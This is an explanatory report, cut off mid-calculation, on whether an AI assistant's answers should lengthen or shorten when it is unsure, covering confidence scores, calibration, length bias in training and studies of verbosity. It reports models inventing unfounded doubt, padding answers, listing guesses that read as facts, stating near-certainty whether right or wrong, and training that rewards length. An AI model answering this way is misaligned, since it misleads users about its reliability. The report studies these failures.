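# Should an AI assistant's answers get shorter or longer when it is unsure?

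## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Their answers range from a single word to several pages and are sometimes wrong. A language model carries some information about how likely its answer is to be right, which developers can extract imperfectly and could use to set the answer's length. An unsure assistant might give a shorter answer than usual, a longer one, or one of the usual length that adds that it is unsure.

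### One question, three answers

A moving cart of 1.5 kg runs into a stationary cart of 0.5 kg and sticks to it. Which property do the two carts share immediately afterwards: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or momentum? The answer is velocity. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this question in an experiment on readers, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, answer it in nine ways, one for each combination of three lengths and three degrees of expressed certainty. Suppose the model puts a probability of only 50 per cent on velocity, and consider three of the nine answers.

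One answer gives only a conclusion with a hedge, meaning words that state uncertainty: "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Another is long and confident. It opens by saying the model is sure, explains that velocity covers both speed and direction, and argues that carts that stick together must end up with the same velocity. The third is also long but full of doubt. It suggests that the carts might move equally fast in different directions, then settles on velocity. This doubt is unfounded, since carts that have stuck together cannot move in different directions. GPT-3.5 had instructions to sound unsure, and it produced a reason to doubt. A better answer of this kind would compare momentum with velocity and explain how to decide between them.

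Under a *shorten-when-unsure* policy, the model would give the bare hedge here and explain at length only when it is confident. Under a *lengthen-when-unsure* policy, it would give the long doubtful answer here, and perhaps just "velocity" when it is confident. Under *confidence-independent length*, the answer's length depends only on the question and the user's wishes, and the model states any doubt in words. A student who asks for an explanation then gets one either way, with "I am not sure" in front if the model is unsure. The long confident answer might be the right length under this policy, but at 50 per cent confidence it breaks the policy because it leaves out the doubt.

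Let the amount of explanation be $E = f(q, u, c)$, where $q$ is the question, $u$ the user's wishes and $c$ the model's confidence. With $q$ and $u$ fixed, $f$ rises with $c$ under shorten-when-unsure, falls with $c$ under lengthen-when-unsure, and does not change with $c$ under confidence-independent length. If $q$ is not fixed, the policies are harder to distinguish. For example, if hard questions need longer answers and also leave the model less sure, an assistant with confidence-independent length will still write more, on average across questions, when it is unsure. For the same reason, we cannot tell from a single answer which policy produced it.

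### Four things that "length" can mean

The "length" of an answer can mean four things. The easiest to measure is word count. The second is *elaboration*, the reasons, details, examples, alternatives and sources that an answer adds to its conclusion, and this is the sense the policies are about. The third is *granularity*, which is how specific a claim is, from coarse ("in the 1870s") to fine ("on 14 March 1879"). The fourth is the number of hedges. These often increase or decrease together, but they can also change independently.

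An answer can be longer without any elaboration. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) told 14 models to answer questions as concisely as possible. The correct answers were at most three words long, but many replies were longer than necessary. Some repeated the question, as when a model wrote "Pistacia has more species" instead of just the name, which was also wrong. Others listed several possible answers, were vague, or added unrequested detail or formatting. Zhang and colleagues link this padding to uncertainty in the model.

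An answer's length is separate from its granularity. In one of their examples, a model was asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries and replied, "It is very large." That reply is four words long but gives much less information than the number would. Longer answers can be coarse too: three paragraphs on Albert Einstein's family and childhood might place his birth only "in the 1870s". The answer "14 March 1879" is short, but it is too specific if the model is sure only of the decade. The coarse claim is always at least as probable as the fine one, because it is true whenever the fine one is. So an assistant can become less likely to be wrong by making a claim coarser, without shortening its answer.

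Hedging makes an answer longer without adding reasons. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the long GPT-3.5 explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34 and the bare statements about 9. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence in the answer, but length was not the only difference, because the long doubtful explanations often contained extra expressions of doubt as well as extra reasoning. Comparing long with short explanations therefore varies at least two things.

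### Where a confidence score comes from

*Confidence* here means the probability that a model assigns, openly or internally, to its answer being correct. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods of estimating it and sorts them into those that use token probabilities, those that use agreement across samples, and those that ask the model about itself. The last group contains two quite different techniques, so this report counts four groups.

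A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to one. For a free answer made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$ after a text $x$, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes the usual product:

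$$\text{confidence} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

This number shrinks as the answer gets longer. Two tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35, though the model was equally sure at every step. A policy that used the raw product to set answer length would partly be reacting to length itself. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, avoid this by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in both cases. They also show how much the score depends on the text before the answer. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the same answers averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that originally produced them.

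The second technique is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and measure how often the answers agree. The third, P(True), is to show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability the model gives to the token for "true". Steyvers and colleagues used this method for short trivia answers.

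Finally, a researcher can ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its own answer and asks for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). This works without access to the model's internals, but some models give almost the same number every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (small by current standards) state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right.

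None of these scores measures correctness. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it with high probability, sample after sample. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to two models and drew three further answers to each. Six of the 17 wrong answers matched all three extra samples. The study is small, but these cases are enough to show that a model's samples can agree on a wrong answer.

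### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an assistant gives ten answers at 80 per cent confidence, and six of them are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right, and a perfectly calibrated assistant would have got eight of the ten. The standard summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

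$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. With all ten answers in one bin, the error is $\lvert 0.8 - 0.6 \rvert = 0.2$.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is measured over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, as the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If all ten answers have the same confidence, every pair is a tie and the score is 0.5. The table shows four sets of confidence scores for the same ten answers.

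| Confidence given to the ten answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to all | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 60% to all | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% to the six right, 80% to the four wrong | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 90% to five right, 70% to one right, 80% to the four wrong | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the four mistakes. The scores in the third row separate every mistake from the correct answers, but their calibration error is nearly twice that of the first row. A rule that changes the length of an answer whenever confidence is below 70 per cent would change every answer in the second row and none in the other two. A developer could fix the rule for the third row by raising the threshold to 85 per cent. No threshold would help in the first two rows, because the six correct answers and the four mistakes have the same score.

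Real scores lie in between. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination of about 0.75 for the token probabilities of GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.78 for P(True) on trivia with a version of GPT-4o. At those levels, if you pair a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong one gets the higher score roughly one time in four. Kim and Kang found an average of 0.70 for stated confidence, while the figure for token probabilities varied from 0.57 to 0.76 when only the preceding text changed. In the small trivia study, Meyer and colleagues got about 0.95 from stated confidence and less than 0.80 from agreement across samples. I would not rank the methods on these results, because the models and questions differ too much.

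### Why training matters

Developers start from a model that already tends towards certain answer lengths. Most assistants are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Further training then pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer long answers for their length, or the reward model scores them higher for it, the assistant learns to write at length whether or not it is sure.

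In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. On one set, made up of web questions, average answers grew from 100 tokens to 230, and length accounted for 98 per cent of the gain in reward. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, automated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for the full procedure. The judges may also have been biased towards longer answers. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, found that length was also the dominant style factor in people's votes on a site where visitors choose between two anonymous answers.

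People's tendency to favour longer answers looks weaker by 2026 but has not gone away. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed some 127,000 votes from a similar French site. After adjusting for formatting, vocabulary and the model behind each answer, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of winning. The figure was 45 per cent among shorter answers and 6 per cent among longer ones. Longer answers may also be more complete, so these votes cannot show that people favour length itself. The preference also varies between people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that, in ratings from late 2023, participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

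Automated judges have changed more. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added padding to answers and told the judges to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answers, while the five judges from 2026 penalized them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between length and verdict for 21 judges, but they used only one benchmark and one set of instructions. In contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank at least 1.3 places better. The medical answers were not deliberately padded, and the longer ones may have contained more useful information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) offers some support for this explanation, because its five judges disagreed about filler but all preferred a complete answer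 to a truncated one.

Reward models matter most for training, and some have overcorrected for a bias towards long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, lengthening correct answers from about 170 words to about 480. An older model scored the longer versions higher. Several newer ones scored them lower, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. All five gave a wrong answer a lower score when it began with "I'm not entirely sure" than when it was stated flatly.

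Training still tends to make answers longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard training method doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while a corrected reward kept it at 1,178 with strong gains in quality. A cruder correction can make a model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward of a model with 3 billion parameters. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. The same training without the penalty did not change its confidence or accuracy.

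## What theory says about when doubt calls for fewer words and when for more

### Grice's maxims

An unsure speaker often has to choose between saying less than the listener needs and saying more than the evidence supports. The philosopher H. P. Grice described this conflict in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), as part of a general account of conversation. He assumed that people who talk to each other normally cooperate, and he listed the rules, or maxims, they expect each other to follow. The maxims of quantity are to be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more so. The maxims of quality are not to say anything you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. The other maxims concern relevance and clarity, and those on clarity include being brief.

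In Grice's example, A and B are planning a holiday in France, and A wants to visit a friend if the detour is short. A asks where the friend lives, and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows this is too vague for planning a route, but A has no reason to think B is being unhelpful, so A concludes that B does not know the town. B has conveyed this uncertainty without adding a hedge.

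Grice thought some maxims mattered more than others. He held that a person who talks for too long deserves milder criticism than one who says something they believe to be false. He also doubted whether the second maxim of quantity was needed, since too much information might merely waste time, though it can also raise side issues or make listeners look for a point that is not there. On this ranking, an unsure assistant should give up detail before truthfulness. But B's coarse reply is longer than the name of a town would have been, and B could have kept to the evidence by saying "Nice, I think". So on Grice's account, an unsure speaker should avoid overstating, but whether to do so with a coarser claim, a hedge or silence remains open.

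### How people choose how precise to be

Psychologists have measured how much error people accept in exchange for precision. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which participants ranked estimates of uncertain quantities. One question, also described in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw the estimates "140–150" and "50–300", learned that the true number was 159, and said which estimate was better. Ninety per cent preferred 140–150, although only 50–300 contains 159.

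Yaniv and Foster explain this with a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure an error against the precision that the speaker claimed. If the true value is $t$ and an estimate has midpoint $m$ and width $g$, the normalized error is $|t-m|/g$, which is 1.4 for the narrow range and 0.06 for the wide one. A wide range also gives the listener less information, and this loss grows roughly with the logarithm of the width. A simple version of their model adds the two:

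$$\text{loss} = \frac{|t-m|}{g} + k \ln g$$

Here $k$ is the weight the listener puts on informativeness. The narrow range has the lower loss if $k$ is above about 0.42. This model suits quantities, where an answer can be slightly off. It doesn't carry over to a question such as which of two drugs a patient should take, because that answer is either right or wrong.

People also seem to try to be informative when they make their own estimates. In the 1997 paper, 43 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95 per cent sure of. Only 43 per cent of the ranges contained the answer. To reach 95 per cent, the median student would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. An estimate of 200–260 million for the population of the United States would then run from below zero to 740 million. The usual explanation for such results is overconfidence. Yaniv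 and Foster propose that people are also reluctant to give uselessly broad answers, partly because listeners credit precision at once and penalise errors later, if at all. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. People who compare AI answers during preference training act like these listeners if they reward detail without checking it.

In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) tested whether people give the most precise answer whose probability of being right passes some threshold. Koriat and Goldsmith had earlier found a similar threshold for deciding whether to answer at all. People withheld the answers they were least sure of, and withheld more answers when the penalty for errors was higher.

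In the new experiments, students answered each of 40 questions about quantities with both a narrow range and a wide one. For example, they gave a three-year period and a ten-year period for Boris Becker's last Wimbledon title. They then chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee. In the first experiment, they chose the narrow answer 41 per cent of the time. The narrow answer was right in half the cases where they chose it, but in only 21 per cent of the cases where they chose the wide one. Overall, 59 per cent of the chosen answers were right, compared with 32 per cent of all the narrow answers and 75 per cent of all the wide ones.

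The second experiment added confidence ratings, whose discrimination was about 0.75, close to what Steyvers and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5. In the third experiment, students lost one shekel for each wrong answer and earned one for each correct wide answer. A correct narrow answer earned two shekels on half of the questions and five on the rest. The confidence threshold for giving the narrow answer was about 0.74 when the reward was two shekels and 0.58 when it was five. The threshold rule predicted about 90 per cent of the students' choices. A rule that compared the two answers' probabilities, as maximizing expected earnings would require, predicted 76 per cent.

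The students' rule did not maximize their earnings. At the five-shekel reward, someone who is 90 per cent sure of the wide answer should switch to the narrow one as soon as its probability passes 0.3, well below 0.58. Still, the students earned an average of 14.6 shekels, against 9.3 for always choosing the wide answer and 3.5 for always choosing the narrow one.

A single confidence threshold doesn't fully explain how people answer when they know very little. To be reasonably sure of when Disney's *Snow White* came out, someone might have to say "between 1880 and 1970". In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let 24 students choose any range they liked and asked them to be as helpful as possible to a friend. The researchers estimated each student's threshold, which averaged 69 per cent. On very hard questions, 45 per cent of the answers fell below the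 student's own threshold, compared with 27 per cent on easier ones. The students could have widened these ranges but mostly did not. Ackerman and Goldsmith conclude that people also have a minimum standard of informativeness, and that they often keep to it even when that means giving answers they doubt.

Another group of students could reply "don't know", and did so on about 38 per cent of the questions. Of the answers they gave, 17 per cent fell below the threshold, compared with 35 per cent for the group without that option. So people who cannot abstain often give a more precise answer than they believe in. The minimum standard also varies with the question. Israeli judges accepted a 30-year range for Franklin Roosevelt's first election as president but not for David Ben-Gurion's arrival in what is now Israel, which every Israeli high-school student learns about.

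These experiments used small groups of students and questions with numerical answers. They also concern the granularity of claims, but whether doubt should make an answer shorter depends on which claims it should include.

### When a claim is worth stating

Suppose that a claim is right with probability $p$. It brings the reader a benefit $b$ if it is right and a harm $c$ if it is wrong, and reading it costs $r$ either way. If leaving the claim out is worth zero, the expected value of stating it is

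$$p\,b - (1-p)\,c - r$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{c+r}{b+c}$$

If $b = 1$, $c = 2$ and $r = 0.1$, an error does twice as much harm as a correct claim does good, and the threshold is $2.1/3 = 0.7$. Suppose a draft has ten claims, whose probabilities of being correct are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.65, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Only the first six exceed the threshold, so the other four are deleted. This raises expected factual precision, the share of claims that are right, from 76 per cent to 91 per cent, and roughly doubles the expected value of the answer, from 1.83 to 3.78. The four deleted claims would, on average, include 2.15 true claims and only 1.85 false ones, but deleting them is still worthwhile because an error does more harm than a correct claim does good.

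The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If errors are harmless, as when a user wants ideas for a cat's name, it falls to 0.1 and all ten claims stay. If an error does ten times as much harm as a correct claim does good, it rises to 0.92 and only three stay. The threshold also depends on how much a claim would benefit the reader. A warning that two medicines might interact could be worth 20 if it is true, and with the original $c$ and $r$ it should be included whenever its probability is above about 0.1. A rule that deleted every claim below 0.7 would remove doubtful warnings that a patient should see.

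The calculation also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. If claims scored 0.8 are right only 60 per cent of the time, they pass the threshold but each leaves the reader 0.3 worse off on average. And the calculation treats each claim as separate, although deleting one can leave another unexplained.

An assistant can also hedge a doubtful claim instead of deleting it. A hedge adds a few words and makes the reader rely on the claim less, which reduces both the harm and the benefit. Suppose a hedge lowers $c$ from 2 to 0.5 and $b$ from 1 to 0.8, and raises $r$ from 0.1 to 0.2. It is then best to state the first five of the ten claims plainly, hedge the next three and delete the last two. This restores two of the four claims deleted under the first calculation. If hedges work this well, the argument supports less shortening than it first seemed to.

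An assistant can also make a doubtful claim less specific. It might be 50 per cent sure of an exact date of birth but 95 per cent sure of the decade. If the decade is worth 0.6 to the reader, stating it has an expected value of 0.37, while stating the exact date has a negative expected value. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents a system that replaces doubtful claims with less specific ones. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) scores answers on a similar principle.

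The same formula implies a limit to coarsening. As a claim becomes vaguer, $b$ falls and the threshold rises, and once $b$ is no larger than $r$, the claim is not worth stating even if it is certain. For example, "between 1880 and 1970" may be true but is hardly worth reading. This limit gives a reason for the minimum standard of informativeness that Ackerman and Goldsmith found in people.

### When doubt adds words

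The calculation so far assigns a value of zero to saying nothing. That is reasonable for a side detail, but a user who asks a question needs some answer. If the assistant is unsure which answer is right, it may have to give several.

Suppose a user asks why a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow, and the assistant should name enough possible causes to have at least a 90 per cent chance of including the true one. If it gives overwatering a probability of 0.92 and two other causes 0.05 and 0.03, it needs to name only overwatering. If it instead gives 0.40 to overwatering, 0.30 to a lack of nitrogen, 0.15 to too little light, 0.10 to pests and 0.05 to something else, it has to name the first four, because the first three add up to only 0.85 and the fourth brings the total to 0.95.

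The result doesn't depend on choosing 90 per cent. Suppose that having the true cause on the list is worth 1 to the reader and that reading each extra candidate subtracts 0.1. A candidate then belongs on the list if its probability is above 0.1. The confident assistant still names one cause, while the doubtful one names three, and pests are exactly on the borderline.

Doubt sometimes calls for a shorter answer than a list. If the candidates have a short common description, the assistant can use that instead, as B did with the South of France. And if there are a hundred equally likely candidates, the assistant would have to list 90 of them to have a 90 per cent chance of including the right one, and none is likely enough to be worth reading. It is better to say "I don't know", perhaps with advice on how to find out. On this argument, the best answer gets longer as doubt grows from slight to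 moderate, then shorter again when the assistant knows almost nothing.

Reasons and ways to check an answer can also be worth more when the conclusion is doubtful. Suppose this extra material lets a reader catch a share $d$ of wrong conclusions and never makes the reader reject a right one. Its expected benefit is then $(1-p)\,d\,c$. If $c = 2$, $d = 0.5$ and the burden of reading is 0.1, the material is worth including whenever $p$ is below 0.9. The benefit is only 0.03 when $p$ is 0.97, but 0.40 when $p$ is 0.60. For the houseplant, the assistant could tell the user to feel whether the soil is wet and to look for insects under the leaves.

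This is the strongest theoretical reason to write more when unsure, but it depends on $d$, which cannot be determined from theory. A soil test gives the user new evidence, but a fluent argument for a wrong conclusion may give none and can make the user less likely to notice the mistake. GPT-3.5's made-up doubts about the two carts would not have helped a student either. Reasons are also useful for learning as well as for catching errors, so a student who wants to understand how collisions work needs the explanation just as much when the assistant is certain.

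### Side details and main conclusions

The two calculations are consistent because they are about different claims. In the doubtful houseplant case, no cause has a probability above 0.40, so any cause the assistant stated as fact would fall below the 0.7 threshold. If the assistant lists the candidates instead, it claims only that the cause is probably one of these four, which has a probability of 0.95 and easily passes.

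Both rules can therefore apply to the same answer. Suppose that the draft about the houseplant also says when the species first reached Europe, with a probability of 0.5. The date does not help the user save the plant, so the assistant should delete it. The diagnosis is the point of the answer, so the assistant should add the other likely causes and ways to tell them apart. The amount of explanation then depends on two kinds of confidence:

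$$E = f(q, u, c_{\text{main}}, c_{\text{side}})$$

Answer length rises with $c_{\text{side}}$, because more of the details pass the threshold. It falls with $c_{\text{main}}$ over most of the range, because a surer assistant needs fewer alternatives and checks. An assistant that is unsure of both might cut 40 words of background and add 40 words of alternatives, which would make its answer more useful without changing its length.

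A policy based on one overall confidence score cannot make this distinction. Shortening every doubtful answer may remove the alternatives along with the background, while lengthening them all may add more details that are probably wrong. Some claims are also hard to classify. The date when a plant reached Europe is a side detail for someone asking why its leaves are yellow but the main point for a historian, so the assistant has to know what the user wants to decide what to cut.

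### What length tells the reader

Readers may also draw conclusions from an answer's length. Suppose an assistant deletes every claim with less than a 0.7 probability of being right. Asked about an obscure scientist, it drafts the ten claims from the earlier example and keeps six, which are right 91 per cent of the time on average. Asked about a famous one, it drafts ten claims, each with a 0.91 probability of being right, and keeps them all. The claims in the two answers are equally reliable on average. A reader may correctly infer from the shorter answer that the assistant knows less about the obscure scientist, but would be wrong to trust its six claims less. Those six are also more reliable on average than the full ten drafted about that scientist.

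A short answer can also mean opposite things under different policies. Suppose that 30 per cent of an assistant's answers are doubtful. Under a shorten-when-unsure policy, let 80 per cent of the doubtful answers and 20 per cent of the confident ones be short. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a short answer is doubtful is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

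If the policy is to lengthen answers when unsure, with the two percentages swapped, the figure is about 0.10. If length does not depend on confidence, and doubtful questions need neither longer nor shorter answers than others, it stays at 0.30. A reader who doesn't know the policy cannot tell which figure applies.

Grice describes a teacher who writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more than that and must know that the employer wants more, so the employer concludes that the student is bad at philosophy. A drew a different conclusion from B's vague reply about the South of France because A could suppose that B did not know the town. Both inferences depend on what the listener believes the speaker knows, and users rarely know what an AI assistant knows. If the assistant leaves a side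 effect it is unsure about out of an answer about a medicine, a user who expects a complete answer may conclude that the medicine does not have that side effect.

Long answers, too, can suggest either doubt or confidence. Grice notes that a speaker who insists something is certain and piles up evidence for it may make the listener wonder how certain it really is. But in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised readers' confidence.

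Granularity is a clearer signal of doubt than length, because it is attached to a particular claim. In the three studies in Yaniv and Foster's 1997 paper, the average correlation between the width of a person's ranges and the size of their errors was between 0.71 and 0.82. The ranges were far too narrow to contain the truth as often as they should have, but wider ranges still tended to go with larger errors. Granularity can also mislead, because someone who says "around five" may know the exact time and think the listener does not need it.

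An assistant can remove much of the ambiguity by saying what it left out. Grice points out that a speaker can cancel an implied meaning by adding a clause. A user who reads "I have left out two possible side effects that I could not confirm" learns in thirteen words that the list is incomplete and that the omissions are due to doubt.

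## What models do now, and what happens when their length is changed

A model's answers may get longer or shorter when it is unsure, even if nobody has chosen a policy. Some researchers check whether long answers go with doubt or mistakes, without changing their length. Others make the same model write more or less and measure how its accuracy changes. The results can differ because a long answer may be a symptom of doubt without causing the mistake. For example, cutting the wrong answer "Pistacia has more species" to "Pistacia" does not make it more accurate.

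### Padding in short answers

Zhang and colleagues call this kind of padding *verbosity compensation* because it resembles how people hesitate when they are unsure. It occurs when a model is told to be concise but gives a reply that could be shorter without losing information. Their five datasets include questions about research papers, whole books and film scripts, and academic subjects.

All 14 models padded some answers on every dataset. Llama 3 70B did so least often, in 13.6 per cent of cases on average. GPT-4o averaged 29.4 per cent over the five datasets. The 50.4 per cent reported for GPT-4 in the paper's summary is GPT-4o's result on the books and film scripts alone.

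The padded answers were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that it contains. The concise answers usually scored higher, even though recall favours long answers, since extra words can add matches but never remove them. The gap was largest for Llama 3 70B on Qasper, the dataset about research papers, where its concise answers had a recall of 55.8 per cent and its padded ones 28.2 per cent. The average gap across models was 20.3 percentage points on Qasper and 12.1 points over all five datasets. In 7 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, the padded answers scored higher, by up to 9.4 points.

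To test whether length is linked to uncertainty, the researchers measured uncertainty in four models, using token probabilities for three open models and disagreement among samples for a closed one. Uncertainty rose with the length of the answer, most sharply at around three tokens. In their explanation, an unsure model spreads its probabilities over many possible first words, so no informative one stands out and it begins with something safe, such as a word from the question. A sentence can rarely end there, so the model has to keep writing.

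Part of this rise may come from how uncertainty is measured. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on how uncertainty arises inside language models, cites evidence that several uncertainty scores meant to correct for length still depend on it.

The experiment also used an unusually strict standard. The prompt asked for a single phrase if possible, the reference answers had at most three words, and any reply of more than three tokens counted as verbose. For example, "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds", a reply to a question about the fastest 40-yard dash in American football, counted as verbose because it included the time. Most questions people ask an assistant need answers longer than three tokens, so we cannot infer from these results whether a model that writes 200 words when it is sure would write 300 when it is not. A smaller test of step-by-step reasoning is slightly more relevant. On academic questions,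 GPT-3.5 had a recall of 81 per cent when it kept every step to ten tokens and 56 per cent when it did not. But this difference may arise because harder questions need longer steps and also cause more mistakes.

Some of the padding looks like the list of candidates that an unsure assistant should give according to theory. When Zhang and colleagues classified the faulty padded answers, 48 per cent of those from Gemini 1.5 Flash on Qasper listed several possibilities. On the academic questions, 68 per cent of its faulty padded answers repeated the question instead. Even the lists may not help the reader. Asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit". The list more or less contained the correct answer, bunny costumes, but nothing in the reply indicated that these were three guesses, so a reader would think the teenagers wore all three.

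Padding can still be useful as a warning to the developer. Zhang and colleagues built a system that discards a padded answer and sends the question to a stronger model. With Mistral 7B answering first and GPT-4o as the stronger model, 16 per cent of the final answers were padded, a smaller share than when GPT-4o answered every question itself.

### Length and mistakes in newer models

A study of more recent models found almost no link between length and correctness. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered each question twice, once unaided and once with a report that a separate system had compiled from a radiology reference collection. All the models received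 the same report.

Without the report, the median length was 280 tokens for correct answers and 256 for incorrect ones. The difference is statistically significant with 5,746 answers, but the effect size, measured by Cliff's delta, was only 0.04. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is longer than a randomly chosen incorrect one, minus the probability that it is shorter. Used as a confidence score, length would have a discrimination of about 0.52, barely better than the 0.50 expected by chance. With the report, the medians were 660 tokens for correct answers and 668 for incorrect ones, and discrimination was 0.50.

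Farajiamiri and colleagues compared answers within each condition. With the report, the typical answer more than doubled in length, and average accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent. Pooling the two conditions could therefore have made longer answers look more accurate, even though the better evidence is the more likely reason for the gain.

The comparison pools all 34 models, whose unaided accuracy ranged from 37 to 88 per cent. If the better models also write more, pooling them could hide a tendency for each model to write more when it is wrong. The study also measured correctness, not confidence, so it does not rule out that models write more when they are unsure. It does show that a reader who sees a single answer to such a question, from an unknown model, learns almost nothing from the answer's length about whether it is right.

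Hedging is not a much better signal than length. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for unhedged answers. Hedging had a discrimination score of 0.56, while token probabilities scored about 0.75 in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, which used different questions. So models often have information about their own reliability that neither the length nor the wording of their answers conveys.

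Models also write a lot when a question is too vague to answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures excess length on prompts where a short reply is enough, and vague prompts were among those that drew long replies of little use. Models seldom use the extra words to say what is missing. *Wrong with Confidence* includes questions that leave out whom or what they are about. Of 471 attempts to answer them, only 27 began by stating an assumption or pointing out the missing information.

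There is little evidence that excess length is going away. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* compared 57 models and found that newer ones were slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21 between release date and excess length. Release date accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation, and in a sample this small the correlation could be due to chance.

Length is more informative when an assistant shows users the reasoning it wrote before answering. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) finds that longer reasoning is more often wrong, though the lengths for right and wrong answers overlap. The model may have run into dead ends, or each extra step may have been another chance to make a mistake. Training may also contribute. A common method spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short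 one, which teaches the model to write more when it is wrong. Long visible reasoning may be a useful warning, but readers cannot assume that uncertainty caused the extra length.

### The accuracy of extra words

To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to change it while keeping the question the same. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, with a target length between 100 and 500 words. An automatic system split each biography into atomic claims, checked them against Wikipedia, and ran a Google search for any claim Wikipedia did not support.

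Factual precision fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 92.2 per cent at 200 and 90.5 per cent at 500. It fell less in descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, from 98.1 per cent at 100 words to 96.9 per cent at 500.

These averages understate the difference between the first words and the later ones. Assume that the claims are spread evenly over the text and that the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography. The precision of the other 400 words is then

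$$\frac{500 \times 0.905 - 100 \times 0.945}{400} = 0.895$$

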